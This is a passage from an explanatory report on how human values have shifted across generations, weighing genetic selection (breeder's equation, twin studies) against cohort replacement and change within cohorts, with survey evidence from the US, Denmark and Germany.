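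*Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (Kulisch, Domínguez Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that the move towards independence extends beyond the United States, but not to every country. In both Western and East Asian countries, younger parents value independence more than older generations did. A broader study found that 39 of 53 countries moved towards individualist values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. Later work shows that the size of the shift varies widely, and that some countries appear to be moving the other way.

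### Mothers' work, housework and marriage

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) coordinates shared questions across national surveys. Its module on family and gender roles includes questions about mothers' employment, marriage and cohabitation. The latest questionnaire, *Family and Changing Gender Roles V* (ISSP, 2021), repeats questions from as far back as 1988 to track changes over time. ISSP (2026) has combined all five rounds, from 1988 to 2022, into one dataset covering 37 countries. ISSP reports that the 2022 round covers 32 countries, including Japan, Taiwan, India and South Africa.

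Acceptance of working mothers has grown along with their number. Gambaro, Spiess and colleagues note in *Should Mama or Papa Work?* (2023) that approval has risen unevenly across social groups and that mothers of young children still often work fewer hours than other women.

Behaviour at home has changed less clearly than stated attitudes. Using ISSP data from 41 countries, *Always the Women?* finds that attitudes to gender roles vary between countries, but the division of housework between men and women is notably similar. *Three-Stage Transitional Theory* (2021) gives some evidence that attitudes and behaviour are coming closer. In most of the 24 countries it covers, the link between people's gender attitudes and their share of the housework grew stronger between 2002 and 2012. If a value is a standard people act on, egalitarian survey answers are better evidence of a changed value where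 the division of housework has changed too.

By 2010, large majorities of Americans already held egalitarian views on some questions about gender roles, and those majorities have grown little since. In Ghenis's GSS figures, 79% of Americans rejected the statement that women are unsuited to politics in 2010, and 82% did in 2024. The larger changes came earlier. Tom W. Smith's *The Emerging 21st Century American Family* (1999) describes profound changes over the previous three decades in both the structure of American families and the values surrounding them.

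Americans have become much more willing to accept divorce, and sex and childbearing outside marriage, while their disapproval of cheating on a spouse has barely changed. In May 2026, Gallup found that 74% of Americans considered divorce morally acceptable and 65% said the same of sex between unmarried people. A majority also accepted having a baby outside marriage, even after acceptance fell sharply that year.

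### Rates of change compared

The table divides the change in each figure by the number of decades between the first and last survey. Some of these averages combine periods with very different rates. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose by about 1 point per decade from 1973 to 1990 and about 16 points per decade from 1990 to 2021, then fell. Small differences between the rates mean little, because the series cover different years and figures already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further in that direction.

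| Attitude among Americans | Source | First | Last | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Black–white marriage | Gallup | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | +14.3 |
| Would be very upset if their child were gay or lesbian | NORC | 64% (1985) | 14% (2024) | −12.8 |
| Support legal same-sex marriage | Gallup | 27% (1996) | 65% (2026) | +12.7 |
| Approve of abortion for any reason | Ghenis | 44% (2010) | 60% (2024) | +11.4 |
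| Put independence among the top three qualities in children (Middletown) | Alwin | 25% (1924) | 76% (1978) | +9.5 |
| Same-sex relations "not wrong at all" | Ghenis | 11% (1973) | 55% (2024) | +8.6 |
| Put strict obedience among the top three (Middletown) | Alwin | 45% (1924) | 17% (1978) | −5.3 |
| Premarital sex always or almost always wrong | *Sexual morality* | 47% (1972) | 20% (2024) | −5.2 |
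| Put obedience among the top three (national) | Alwin | 30% (1973–75) | 33% (1983–84) | about +3 |
| Favour requiring gun permits | Ghenis | 74% (2010) | 70% (2024) | −2.9 |
| Reject the claim that women are unsuited to politics | Ghenis | 79% (2010) | 82% (2024) | +2.1 |
| Put good manners among the top three (Middletown) | Alwin | 31% (1924) | 23% (1978) | −1.4 |
| Extramarital sex always or almost always wrong | *Sexual morality* | nearly all (1970s) | nearly all (2024) | about 0 |

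## Could genetic change explain the shift?

Twin studies find that genes influence people's religiosity and political views, so genetic change could in principle shift a population's average on either. But it can't explain most of the changes described so far. Gene frequencies change too slowly, and where religious people have more children than others, any genetic effect should make the next generation more religious.

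Genetic change can be ruled out as the explanation for some of these shifts without any calculation. Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations recently fell over about three years, too short a time for births and deaths to alter the population much. American cohorts also became less religious as they aged, though their members' genomes stayed the same. Genetic change is harder to rule out for differences between parents and children, because each generation inherits a slightly different mix of gene variants.

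### How fast gene frequencies change

Mutation, selection, migration and chance all change a population's mix of genetic variants. Every child is born with a few dozen new mutations, but each starts as a single copy in one person and has almost no effect on the population's average within three generations. Selection changes the mix when carriers of a variant have more or fewer children than other people.

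In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) measured recent selection in Iceland. They used a *polygenic score* for years of schooling, which adds up a person's gene variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with schooling. Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

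To turn this into a rate of change, Kong and colleagues halved the effect for women, because a mother passes on half of her genes, and divided it by the women's average of 2.84 children. This gave the mothers' contribution, a fall of about 0.015 standard deviations in the next generation's average score. After adding the fathers' contribution and adjusting for people with high scores having children later, they estimated a fall of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The measured fall among people born since 1940 was 0.012 per decade, which agrees with the estimate within sampling error. A similar score for height showed no trend.

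The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling. If all genetic influences account for 30% of the variation, and the unmeasured part affects fertility in the same way, the whole genetic component fell by about 0.028 standard deviations per decade. By the same reasoning, genetic change would have lowered IQ by 0.3 points per decade. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, according to an analysis that Kong and colleagues cite. If IQ rose similarly in Iceland, the environment raised it about ten times as fast as genetic change lowered it.

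British data suggest changes of a similar size for other traits. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* covers 409,629 people of European descent in UK Biobank, a large health database. Average polygenic scores for several of the 33 traits examined moved by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Some of that change may reflect emigration or differences in who volunteered for the database.

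Ancient DNA gives a much longer record. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the remains of 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East. They identified 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant steadily more or less common, far more than earlier work had found. One of the most strongly favoured variants, a major risk factor for coeliac disease, rose from about 0% to about 20% of gene copies in 4,000 years, an average of half a percentage point per century. At the median strength of selection they measured, the frequency of a variant found in 13% of gene copies would change by well under half a percentage point in three generations.

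Akbari and colleagues also found that, in most of the cases they highlight, combinations of variants linked to complex traits shifted by about one standard deviation or less over ten thousand years. The genetic score for schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly more than 2,000 years ago. The recent Icelandic decline is about 16 times as fast as that average rise. Selection can reverse direction, so a rate measured over a few decades can be much higher than the average over millennia. The Icelandic rate is the better one to use when comparing grandparents with grandchildren.

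Migration can change a population's genes faster than selection. But newcomers usually differ from residents in upbringing as well as ancestry, so if the average shifts after large-scale migration, researchers cannot tell from the shift alone which difference mattered. They can reduce this problem by studying people with local ancestry. Kong and colleagues, for example, included only people whose parents and four grandparents all appear in Iceland's genealogical records.

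### The breeder's equation

A rate for schooling is only a rough guide to religion. Animal and plant breeders have a formula for calculating how much selection a given change would require:

R = h²S

- *S*, the selection differential, is the average of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for their whole generation.
- *h²* is *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. The equation uses a narrow version that counts only genetic effects that add together, because parents pass these on predictably.
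- *R*, the response, is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next if the environment stays the same.

If a farmer breeds only from cows that give 10 litres a day more than the herd average, and the heritability of milk yield is 0.3, the cows' daughters should give about 3 litres more than the old average. The other 7 litres of the parents' advantage came from things they did not pass on, such as better feed or luck.

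In Denmark, 79% of older adults identify with a religion, compared with about 53% of younger adults. To apply the equation to this gap, suppose that religious inclination follows a bell curve and that everyone above a fixed threshold identifies with a religion. For 79% of people to be above the threshold, the average must be 0.81 standard deviations above it. For 53%, the average must be only 0.08 standard deviations above it. The response that selection would have to produce is therefore a fall in the average of about 0.73 standard deviations.

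With an illustrative heritability of 0.4, S = −0.73 / 0.4, or about −1.8. The parents of the younger Danes would have had to be, on average, 1.8 standard deviations less religious than their generation. This would happen if only the least religious 8 to 9% had children. The table shows the results for other values.

| Assumed heritability | How far below their generation's average parents would have to be | Equivalent to only this share, the least religious, having children |
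|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.7 standard deviations | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 standard deviations | 8–9% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 standard deviations | 27% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 standard deviations | 54% |

Even if religious inclination were entirely heritable, genetic change could explain the shift in Denmark only if the more religious 46% of a generation had remained childless, and nothing like that happened.

The Icelandic rate is a more realistic guide to what selection can do. The genetic component of schooling fell by 0.028 of its own standard deviations per decade, or about 0.016 standard deviations of schooling itself. Over 30 years, that is about 0.05 standard deviations of schooling. A change of that size in religious inclination would have lowered Danish affiliation from 79% to between 77% and 78%.

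The calculation assumes that the two age groups are one generation apart, that the gap is not an effect of aging, and that the threshold and the spread of the bell curve stayed the same. If the change took two generations, the requirement would be less extreme, but with a heritability of 0.4, the most religious 57% of each generation would still have had to be childless.

A heritability of 0.4 is probably too high for affiliation. The University of Bremen's *Religiousness is in our genes our religious confession is not* describes a meta-analysis by the psychologist Christian Kandler of twin and family studies published since 1999. The meta-analysis found genetic influences on the strength of people's beliefs and on how far religious practice shapes their daily lives, but not on which confession they belong to. If affiliation were not heritable at all, R would be zero however strong the selection.

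### Which way selection pushes

Selection could explain a decline in religion only if less religious people had more children. But more religious people have more children, both within Israel and in comparisons between countries.

Suppose, for illustration, that affiliated Danes in the older generation had 20% more children than unaffiliated ones. On the same bell-curve model, parents would then be about 0.05 standard deviations more religious than their generation as a whole. With a heritability of 0.4, the response to selection would be 0.02 standard deviations, enough to raise affiliation by about half a percentage point. The environment would have had to offset this rise as well as produce the whole 26-point fall.

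The breeder's equation can give the wrong answer when the trait itself does not cause the difference in fertility. Kong and colleagues found that Icelandic men with more schooling had slightly more children, after adjusting for the polygenic score, while men with higher scores had fewer. A prediction based only on men's schooling would have got the direction of genetic change wrong. Variants associated with religiousness could likewise become rarer even where religious people have larger families. But at rates close to those measured in Iceland or Britain, this change would be far too small to explain the Danish gap.

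### What twin studies measure

Heritability estimates usually come from comparing twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genome, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. The simplest estimate doubles the difference between the two correlations:

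h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier study in which the correlations for authoritarianism, corrected for measurement error, were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.56. For social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which gives a heritability of only 0.08. Earlier research typically put heritability at 0.30 to 0.50 for authoritarianism and about 0.30 for social dominance orientation. *Political Attitude and Fertility* reports heritabilities of 0.30 to 0.64 for various measures of political attitudes.

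People tend to choose partners who share their politics. This makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the formula behind these figures assumes, so the formula underestimates heritability. To correct for this, Kandler and colleagues included parents and other siblings in their study of 1,440 German twin families. They found that genes influenced both traits, and that parents also influenced their children's authoritarianism in non-genetic ways.

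The scale used to estimate the heritability of authoritarianism asks people whether obedience, discipline and virtue are the keys to a good life. Yet the share of Middletown mothers who stressed strict obedience fell by more than half between 1924 and 1978. So an attitude can be substantially heritable and still change greatly in two generations, because heritability doesn't measure how firmly genes fix a trait.

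### Lewontin's seeds

The geneticist Richard Lewontin used a thought experiment to show that a trait can be fully heritable within two groups even when the environment causes the whole difference between them. Someone takes two handfuls of seed from a sack of genetically varied corn and plants one in a plot with every nutrient the plants need and the other in a plot that lacks some of them. Conditions are uniform within each plot, so any differences in height among its plants are genetic, and heritability is 100%. Yet the plants in the poor plot are shorter on average, and this difference is entirely environmental, because both handfuls came from the same sack.

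Birth cohorts are like the plots. A simple model of a person's level of a trait is P = G + E + c, where G is the genetic contribution, E is the effect of circumstances that differ between people in the same cohort, and c is the effect of conditions that everyone in the cohort shares. Heritability within the cohort is the variance of G divided by the variance of P. Because c is the same for everyone in the cohort, it adds nothing to either variance, so it can shift the cohort's average by any amount without changing heritability.

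The heritability of a trait within one group therefore doesn't show what causes a difference between that group and another. *How heritability misleads about race* makes this objection to *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that used the heritability of IQ among white people to argue for a genetic explanation of the gap between Black and white Americans.

The formula assumes that a change in conditions affects everyone equally, but people with different genotypes can respond differently. If a village expects everyone in church each Sunday, both devout and indifferent people will go, and genetic differences in inclination will barely affect attendance. Once attendance is optional, the same differences may affect it a great deal. Heritability would rise while average attendance fell, with no change in anyone's genes.

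We would want to know the norm of reaction, or how each genotype would turn out in other environments. Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted in 2006) that heritability cannot supply this, because it depends on the genotypes and environments in the population studied. A twin study of Danes today gives no information about how the same twins would have turned out in the Denmark of 1900.

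### How a small change in the environment can have a large effect

The seeds show that large environmental changes are compatible with high heritability, but not that the environment could plausibly have changed enough. The psychologist Arthur Jensen's model made this a serious problem for IQ. It attributed only a small share of the variation between people to environment, so only an extreme environmental change could raise the average much. Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, note that scores had risen by 9 to 20 points in a generation in many countries. On Jensen's model, the new generation's average environment would have to match the best 0.1% of environments in the previous one.

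The same kind of calculation gives a plausible result for Danish affiliation. If heritability is 0.4, the remaining 60% of the variance is environmental, and a shift of one standard deviation in environment corresponds to about 0.77 standard deviations of religious inclination. A fall of 0.73 standard deviations in inclination then requires an environmental shift of 0.94 standard deviations. The average younger Dane would have grown up in surroundings more secular than those of about 83% of older Danes.

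American approval of interracial marriage, however, rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, a shift of 3.3 standard deviations on the same bell-curve model. With the same assumed heritability, the average environment in 2021 would have to be as favourable to approval as one that about 1 in 100,000 Americans had in 1958. Selection doesn't explain the shift, since it would have to be even stronger here. The most likely mistake is the assumption that the range of environments in 1958 limits the effect a later environment can have. In 1958 hardly any Americans, however liberal their families, lived in a society where nearly everyone approved.

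Flynn and Dickens use basketball to explain how such an environment can develop from modest beginnings. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys the game more, plays more, gets picked for the team and receives coaching. The small genetic advantage has led to a much better environment for learning basketball, and that environment produces most of the eventual difference in skill. Identical twins raised apart would both tend to follow this path, so a twin study would count the effects of practice and coaching as genetic and estimate high heritability, even though much of the effect came through the environment.

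One generation has no such genetic advantage over another, but a change in society can start the same process. If television makes basketball popular, more people play, the average player improves, and everyone has to improve further to keep up. Flynn and Dickens call this feedback the *social multiplier*. In their model, plausible initial changes in the environment can raise IQ by 20 points in one generation, even if twin studies put its heritability at 75%.

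In a simplified version of the multiplier, each person's religious commitment is x = a + m·x̄, where a is what their own inclinations and circumstances would produce, x̄ is the average commitment of the people around them, and m is the strength of that influence. Averaging over everyone gives x̄ = ā / (1 − m), where ā is the average of a. If m were 0.75, any change in ā would change x̄ by four times as much, so a fall of about 0.18 standard deviations in ā would produce the Danish fall of 0.73.

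Flynn and Dickens designed their model for abilities, and extending it to values is a conjecture. Religion does seem to have the kind of feedback the model requires. According to the University of Bremen, an adult's religiousness appears to depend a good deal on their partner's. Kandler and colleagues similarly suggest that young conservatives may choose friends and news sources that reinforce an inherited leaning. But the size of m for religion is unknown, and the model does not explain what started the change.

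### What the genome constrains

Genes help explain why some people are more religious or more authoritarian than others in the same cohort. This doesn't require genes for believing in God or voting a certain way. Kandler thinks genetic differences in religiousness probably work through personality traits such as trustworthiness and tolerance. An essay discussed earlier argues that the genome hard-codes only simple mental machinery, and that can be true even though values are partly heritable. The same inherited temperament might make someone a regular churchgoer in one generation and a committed volunteer in the next.

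Twin studies can't detect what the genome does identically in everyone. Humans have two legs for genetic reasons, but the number of legs has a heritability close to zero, because most people with fewer lost one through accident or illness. An inherited tendency to care for one's own children could be just as universal, and its heritability just as low. A value's heritability, whether low or high, is therefore no evidence of whether the value can change.

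A long period of stability also does not show that genes keep an attitude fixed. Americans' steady disapproval of extramarital affairs may reflect a limit set by human jealousy, or only that affairs still do the same harm. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study societies where marriage works differently.

With nearly the same gene pool, attitudes can vary at least as much as they have between generations. Attitudes toward interracial marriage have already shifted across almost the whole scale.

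## Do people change their minds, or do new generations replace old ones?

Both happen, and the balance depends on the subject and the decade. In *cohort replacement*, a population's average view shifts because older cohorts die and younger ones with different views take their place, even if nobody changes their mind. In *intracohort change*, the average shifts because views change within cohorts. If most change came from replacement, the human record is mainly evidence of how new minds form in new surroundings. It is weaker evidence about how minds drift after they have formed, which is the worry about deployed AI models.

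American opinion has changed in both ways. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. By 2019 only a quarter did, yet The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation* found that views within each cohort were almost the same as 47 years earlier. The main supporters of a ban had been people born before 1928, and few of them were still alive. Support for same-sex marriage, by contrast, rose among people who had long been adults. Pew Research Center found that over roughly the decade to 2015, it rose by 9 points among Baby Boomers and by 16 points among the generation before them, who were by then in their seventies and eighties.

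### Splitting a trend into two parts

Most trends combine people changing their minds with new generations replacing old ones. In 1989, the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published a simple way to separate the two effects. In an invented example, pollsters survey a country in 1990 and again in 2020, and each sample has two cohorts of equal size.

| | Approve in 1990 | Approve in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1930 | 20% | (no longer surveyed) |
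| Born in 1960 | 40% | 50% |
| Born in 1990 | (not yet surveyed) | 70% |
| Whole sample | 30% | 60% |

Firebaugh's method fits a straight-line equation to all the answers:

approval = k + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

Here *b* is the yearly change within a cohort. The 1960 cohort rose 10 points in 30 years, so *b* is a third of a point. The difference that each later year of birth makes, among people surveyed at the same time, is *c*. Cohorts born 30 years apart differ by 20 points in both surveys, so *c* is two thirds of a point. The two parts of the trend are then:

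- intracohort change = *b* × years between the surveys = 1/3 × 30 = 10 points
- cohort replacement = *c* × rise in the average birth year, from 1945 to 1975 = 2/3 × 30 = 20 points

Together they make up the 30-point rise. In real surveys the two parts rarely add up exactly to the total change, because opinion doesn't change in a straight line. The difference is the residual.

The split includes assumed changes of mind as well as observed ones. Only the 1960 cohort took part in both surveys. It made up half of each sample, so its 10-point rise added 5 points to the average. Replacing the 1930 cohort with the 1990 cohort added the other 25. Firebaugh's method attributes 10 points to intracohort change because it assumes that the 1990 cohort followed the same upward trend as the 1960 cohort, from a starting level of 60% that nobody observed.

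### Why age, period and cohort cannot be separated

A more serious difficulty is that a person's age is always the survey date minus their year of birth, so researchers can't vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. An *age effect* comes from growing older, a *period effect* from events that reach everyone at a particular date, and a *cohort effect* from having grown up at a particular time. Comparing age groups in one survey mixes up age and cohort effects, as with the age gap in Senegal, and following one cohort for 30 years mixes up age and period effects.

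At least two histories would produce exactly the invented figures of 20%, 40%, 50% and 70%. In one, aging has no effect, each cohort is 20 points more approving than the cohort born 30 years earlier, and the changing times add 10 points at every age. In the other, the cohorts don't differ, people lose 20 points of approval between the ages of 30 and 60, and the changing times add 30 points at every age. Replacement contributes nothing in the second history, but Firebaugh's method would still attribute 20 points to it. The method's replacement component combines cohort and age effects, and its intracohort component combines period and age effects.

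Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that the problem is general. If *a*, *p* and *c* are the true yearly effects of age, period and cohort, then *a* + *v*, *p* − *v* and *c* + *v* fit the data equally well for any number *v*. Surveys that follow the same people over time have the same problem, because people get a year older with each calendar year.

However, only the straight-line part of each effect is hidden. Researchers can still see bends and jumps, so a sudden rise at all ages in one year points to a period effect. They can also narrow the possibilities by stating an assumption. If we assume that aging from 30 to 60 lowers approval by at most 5 points, the cohorts in the example must differ by at least 15 points.

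### Same-sex relations in three periods

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's method to the General Social Survey (GSS) question on same-sex relations. Change within cohorts accounts for 58% of the 46.5-point rise in "not wrong at all" answers between 1973 and 2018, and cohort replacement for 37%, with 5% left over. According to Kranjac and Wagmiller, Dawn Baunach's 2011 study of attitudes to gay marriage between 1988 and 2006 also found that change within cohorts mattered much more than replacement.

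Dividing the 45 years into three periods gives a more varied picture, in percentage points:

| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about +17 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about +27 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Cohort replacement added between a quarter and half a point a year throughout. Change within cohorts rose from −0.3 points a year in the first period to +1.3 in the last, so it produced most of the acceleration. Before 1991 the two processes nearly cancelled out, so overall opinion looked stable even though each new cohort was more accepting than the last.

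Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that cohorts became less accepting before 1991 because they were aging. The method cannot distinguish this from a change that made people of all ages less accepting. But the later rise in acceptance is hard to attribute to aging. If growing a year older has roughly the same effect in every decade, the difference between −0.3 and +1.3 must come from changes in society.

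When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, the estimated replacement effect over the whole period fell by 46%, while the estimated change within cohorts barely moved. This suggests that later cohorts were more accepting partly because they differed in these characteristics, not only because they were born later.

In the recent reversal, national acceptance fell by about 7 points between 2021 and 2024, and it probably fell more within cohorts. At the 2002–2018 rate, cohort replacement alone would have raised acceptance by about 1.5 points over those years, so the fall within cohorts was more than 8 points, unless changes in survey method produced some of it.

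### Following the same people

A cohort's average doesn't show which of its members changed, or whether they later changed back. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can show this. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three GSS panels from 2006 to 2014. Each panel interviewed the same adults three times over four years. The study covered 183 attitudes, beliefs and behaviours, and compared two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer *y* in wave *t* of the survey:

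- **Settled dispositions:** *y*ₜ = *U* + *e*ₜ. The person has a fixed baseline *U*, and passing influences *e* push each answer away from it temporarily.
- **Active updating:** *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ. Each answer starts from the previous one, so whatever moved it has a lasting effect.

Two interviews cannot distinguish these accounts, because a changed answer fits both. A third can. Suppose someone opposes a policy in 2008 and supports it in 2010. If people update, the 2010 answer is the best guide to what this person will answer in 2012. If they have settled dispositions, the 2008 answer is just as good a guide, because each is the same baseline plus some noise. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

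expected *y*₃ = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁]

where φ is the weight on the more recent answer and β measures how predictable people are overall. With settled dispositions φ is 0.5, and with more updating it moves towards 1.

For 75 of the 183 items, a model with φ fixed at 0.5 fitted best, so there was no evidence of updating. For most of the others, φ was only slightly higher. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

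That figure is somewhat too low, because the expected 129 already includes some people who had changed permanently. If *x* people changed permanently and the rest split evenly, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, which gives *x* = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Even so, about six in seven of the changed answers look temporary. These will include both passing moods and mistakes in answering or recording, which the test cannot separate.

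The test also cannot detect a shift of the same size and direction in everyone, because the constant α would absorb it and φ would not reflect it. The results could therefore point to settled dispositions even while the whole population was changing.

Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), dealt with part of this problem by modelling the averages as well. It analysed the same 183 items separately in each panel, which gave 536 datasets. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of the datasets and the active updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. A stricter model, in which neither people's baselines nor the national average changed, still fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably.

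Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is a useful check on the method, because people who buy a gun normally keep it.

Slow change is easy to miss in these four-year panels, however. An attitude rising by 1 point a year moves only 4 points in that time, but 30 points in three decades. Similarly, if a different 1% of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, a fifth of them would have changed after 40 years.

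### Longer panels find more change

Philipp Lersch's *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023) used six household panels from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades. Lersch compared models of a fixed baseline and step-by-step updating with one in which each person's answers can follow their own straight line up or down. According to the summary in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, the model with individual trends fitted best for 297 of 428 items, and the fixed-baseline model fitted best for 112. So adults do change lastingly on most subjects, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If everyone moved that far in the same direction on an evenly divided question, support would rise from 50% to about 53% in a decade.

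Lersch's result therefore contradicts the earlier studies less than the counts suggest. Kiley and Vaisey also found some updating on most items, and both sets of results imply that the updating is small. Edelmann and colleagues argue against asking whether people change at all, because with enough data the answer is nearly always yes. They measured what share of the lasting variation in people's answers came from change during the survey rather than from differences that already existed. Across 609 items from seven panels, the median share was 9.4%, and no item exceeded 26%. The share was especially low for religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties, and higher for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders or parties.

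These percentages describe why people differ from one another, not why a society's average moves. If everyone shifted steadily by 0.3 standard deviations over a panel, support on an evenly divided question would rise from 50% to about 62%. That is a large change for a society, but it would make up less than 1% of the lasting variation, because the differences between people are so much larger. The differences present when a panel began also include any changes of mind that older members had already made as adults. A low percentage is good evidence that adults mostly keep their place relative to one another, but it doesn't show that intracohort change is unimportant for long-term trends.

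### Which subjects change by replacement

Answers to all six GSS questions about gay rights showed active updating between 2006 and 2014. Support for legalising marijuana also grew over the same period, but Kiley and Vaisey found little updating there and attribute the growth mainly to generational replacement. They suggest that gay rights differed because the issue was prominent and because party leaders changed their positions. This explanation is plausible, but one prominent issue is not enough to confirm it.

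Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, looked for a more general pattern. They took 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and had 802 people rate online how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each one. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest in most countries. The researchers then calculated

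τ = variance explained by birth cohort alone / variance explained when each cohort can also change over time

A τ close to 1 means that allowing for change within cohorts adds almost nothing. Subjects that people found harder to discuss tended to have a higher τ. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty was associated with an increase of about 0.15 in τ, and the pattern held in all eight countries. People may hold such views more deeply, or they may discuss them so rarely that they seldom hear anything that would make them reconsider, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

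In the United States, τ for the justifiability of homosexuality was about 0.67. This is compatible with a great deal of change within cohorts, so it need not conflict with the finding that Americans changed their views of same-sex relations mostly within cohorts. τ is not on the same scale as the share of change that happened within cohorts. In the invented example above, that share was a third, yet τ would be 0.96. Later surveys contain later cohorts, so birth year alone predicts much of what also changed with time.

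*Revisiting the role of education in attitudes toward immigration* finds that in Europe, differences between cohorts explain more of the variation in cultural attitudes to immigration than differences between survey years do (2.6% against 1.2%). For economic attitudes to immigration, differences between survey years explain more (2.2% against 1.1%). People may revise their views of immigration's economic effects as conditions change, though all four percentages are small.

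Religious behaviour was among the things most likely to change lastingly in the GSS panels. Half of the datasets on behaviours such as churchgoing favoured updating, but religious identification hardly changed in the longer panels. This fits the sequence described earlier, in which attendance declines before affiliation.

In the World Values Survey, child-rearing questions were among those on which answers changed mostly within cohorts. Kiley and Vaisey also found some updating on whether children should obey or think for themselves, and suggest that having children may change people's answers. These findings are surprising because child-rearing questions come closer than most to measuring values, so one might expect the answers to be unusually settled.

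### When people are most open to change

The panels suggest that people form most of their lasting views before or during early adulthood. Much of this evidence is indirect, because the GSS interviews only adults. Kiley and Vaisey found that many views were already stable in adults and inferred that these views had formed before 18. They could observe some other views settling during adulthood. Respondents aged 30 or under showed updating on whether most people can be trusted and on whether they were liberal or conservative, while older respondents showed none.

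That pattern was not universal. Of the 108 items with any updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger people updated more on 14 of these and older people on 8, including the question of whether aging parents should live with their children. Many people have no reason to think hard about that question until their own parents grow old.

Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, found that six major events of adult life had no substantial effect across 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences, whatever the age at which they happened. The events were marrying, having a first child, losing a spouse through separation or death, starting work, becoming unemployed and retiring. The study used four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. To separate the effect of each event from general trends, it compared how people's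 answers changed after the event with how they changed among people who had not gone through it.

Lasting change in adults is more common when something outside the person supports it. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see them the following week. Switching parties can involve a public registration, and American adults of all ages were more likely to make a lasting change of party than a lasting change in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. The shift on gay rights had similar support, as people heard politicians they trusted endorse same-sex marriage and more of them came to know openly gay friends and relatives.

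## What changed the values, if the genes did not?

Researchers have good evidence that political systems, television and schooling can each change people's attitudes or the way they live. Most of the measured effects are small compared with the shifts in religion and family life described so far. Researchers have proposed several broader theories to explain those shifts, but each fits some countries or periods poorly.

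Researchers can't tell from long-run trends what changed people's values, because incomes rose and schooling, television and contraception spread over the same decades. They therefore look for *natural experiments*, in which outside events expose only some people to a possible cause, for reasons unrelated to their views.

### The division of Germany

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist state that managed the economy and provided for most needs, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) compared the two groups after reunification. They used a household panel in which respondents said, in 1997 and 2002, who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. They counted anyone who answered "only the state" or "mostly the state" as favouring state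 provision.

In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to favour state provision of financial security than West Germans with similar incomes, education and families. About a quarter of the gap seems to reflect economic interest, since the east was poorer and received large transfers from the west. The gap was also wider among people who had lived longer under communism. It was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who had lived under communism only as children and young teenagers, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier.

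Between 1997 and 2002 the gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace it would have closed 20 to 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared the full samples with people who answered in both years, and estimated that two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds and one third from changes in the mix of cohorts. The pace did not last, and when the panel survey repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans still favoured state provision more than West Germans did. Most of the narrowing since 2002 had come from cohort replacement.

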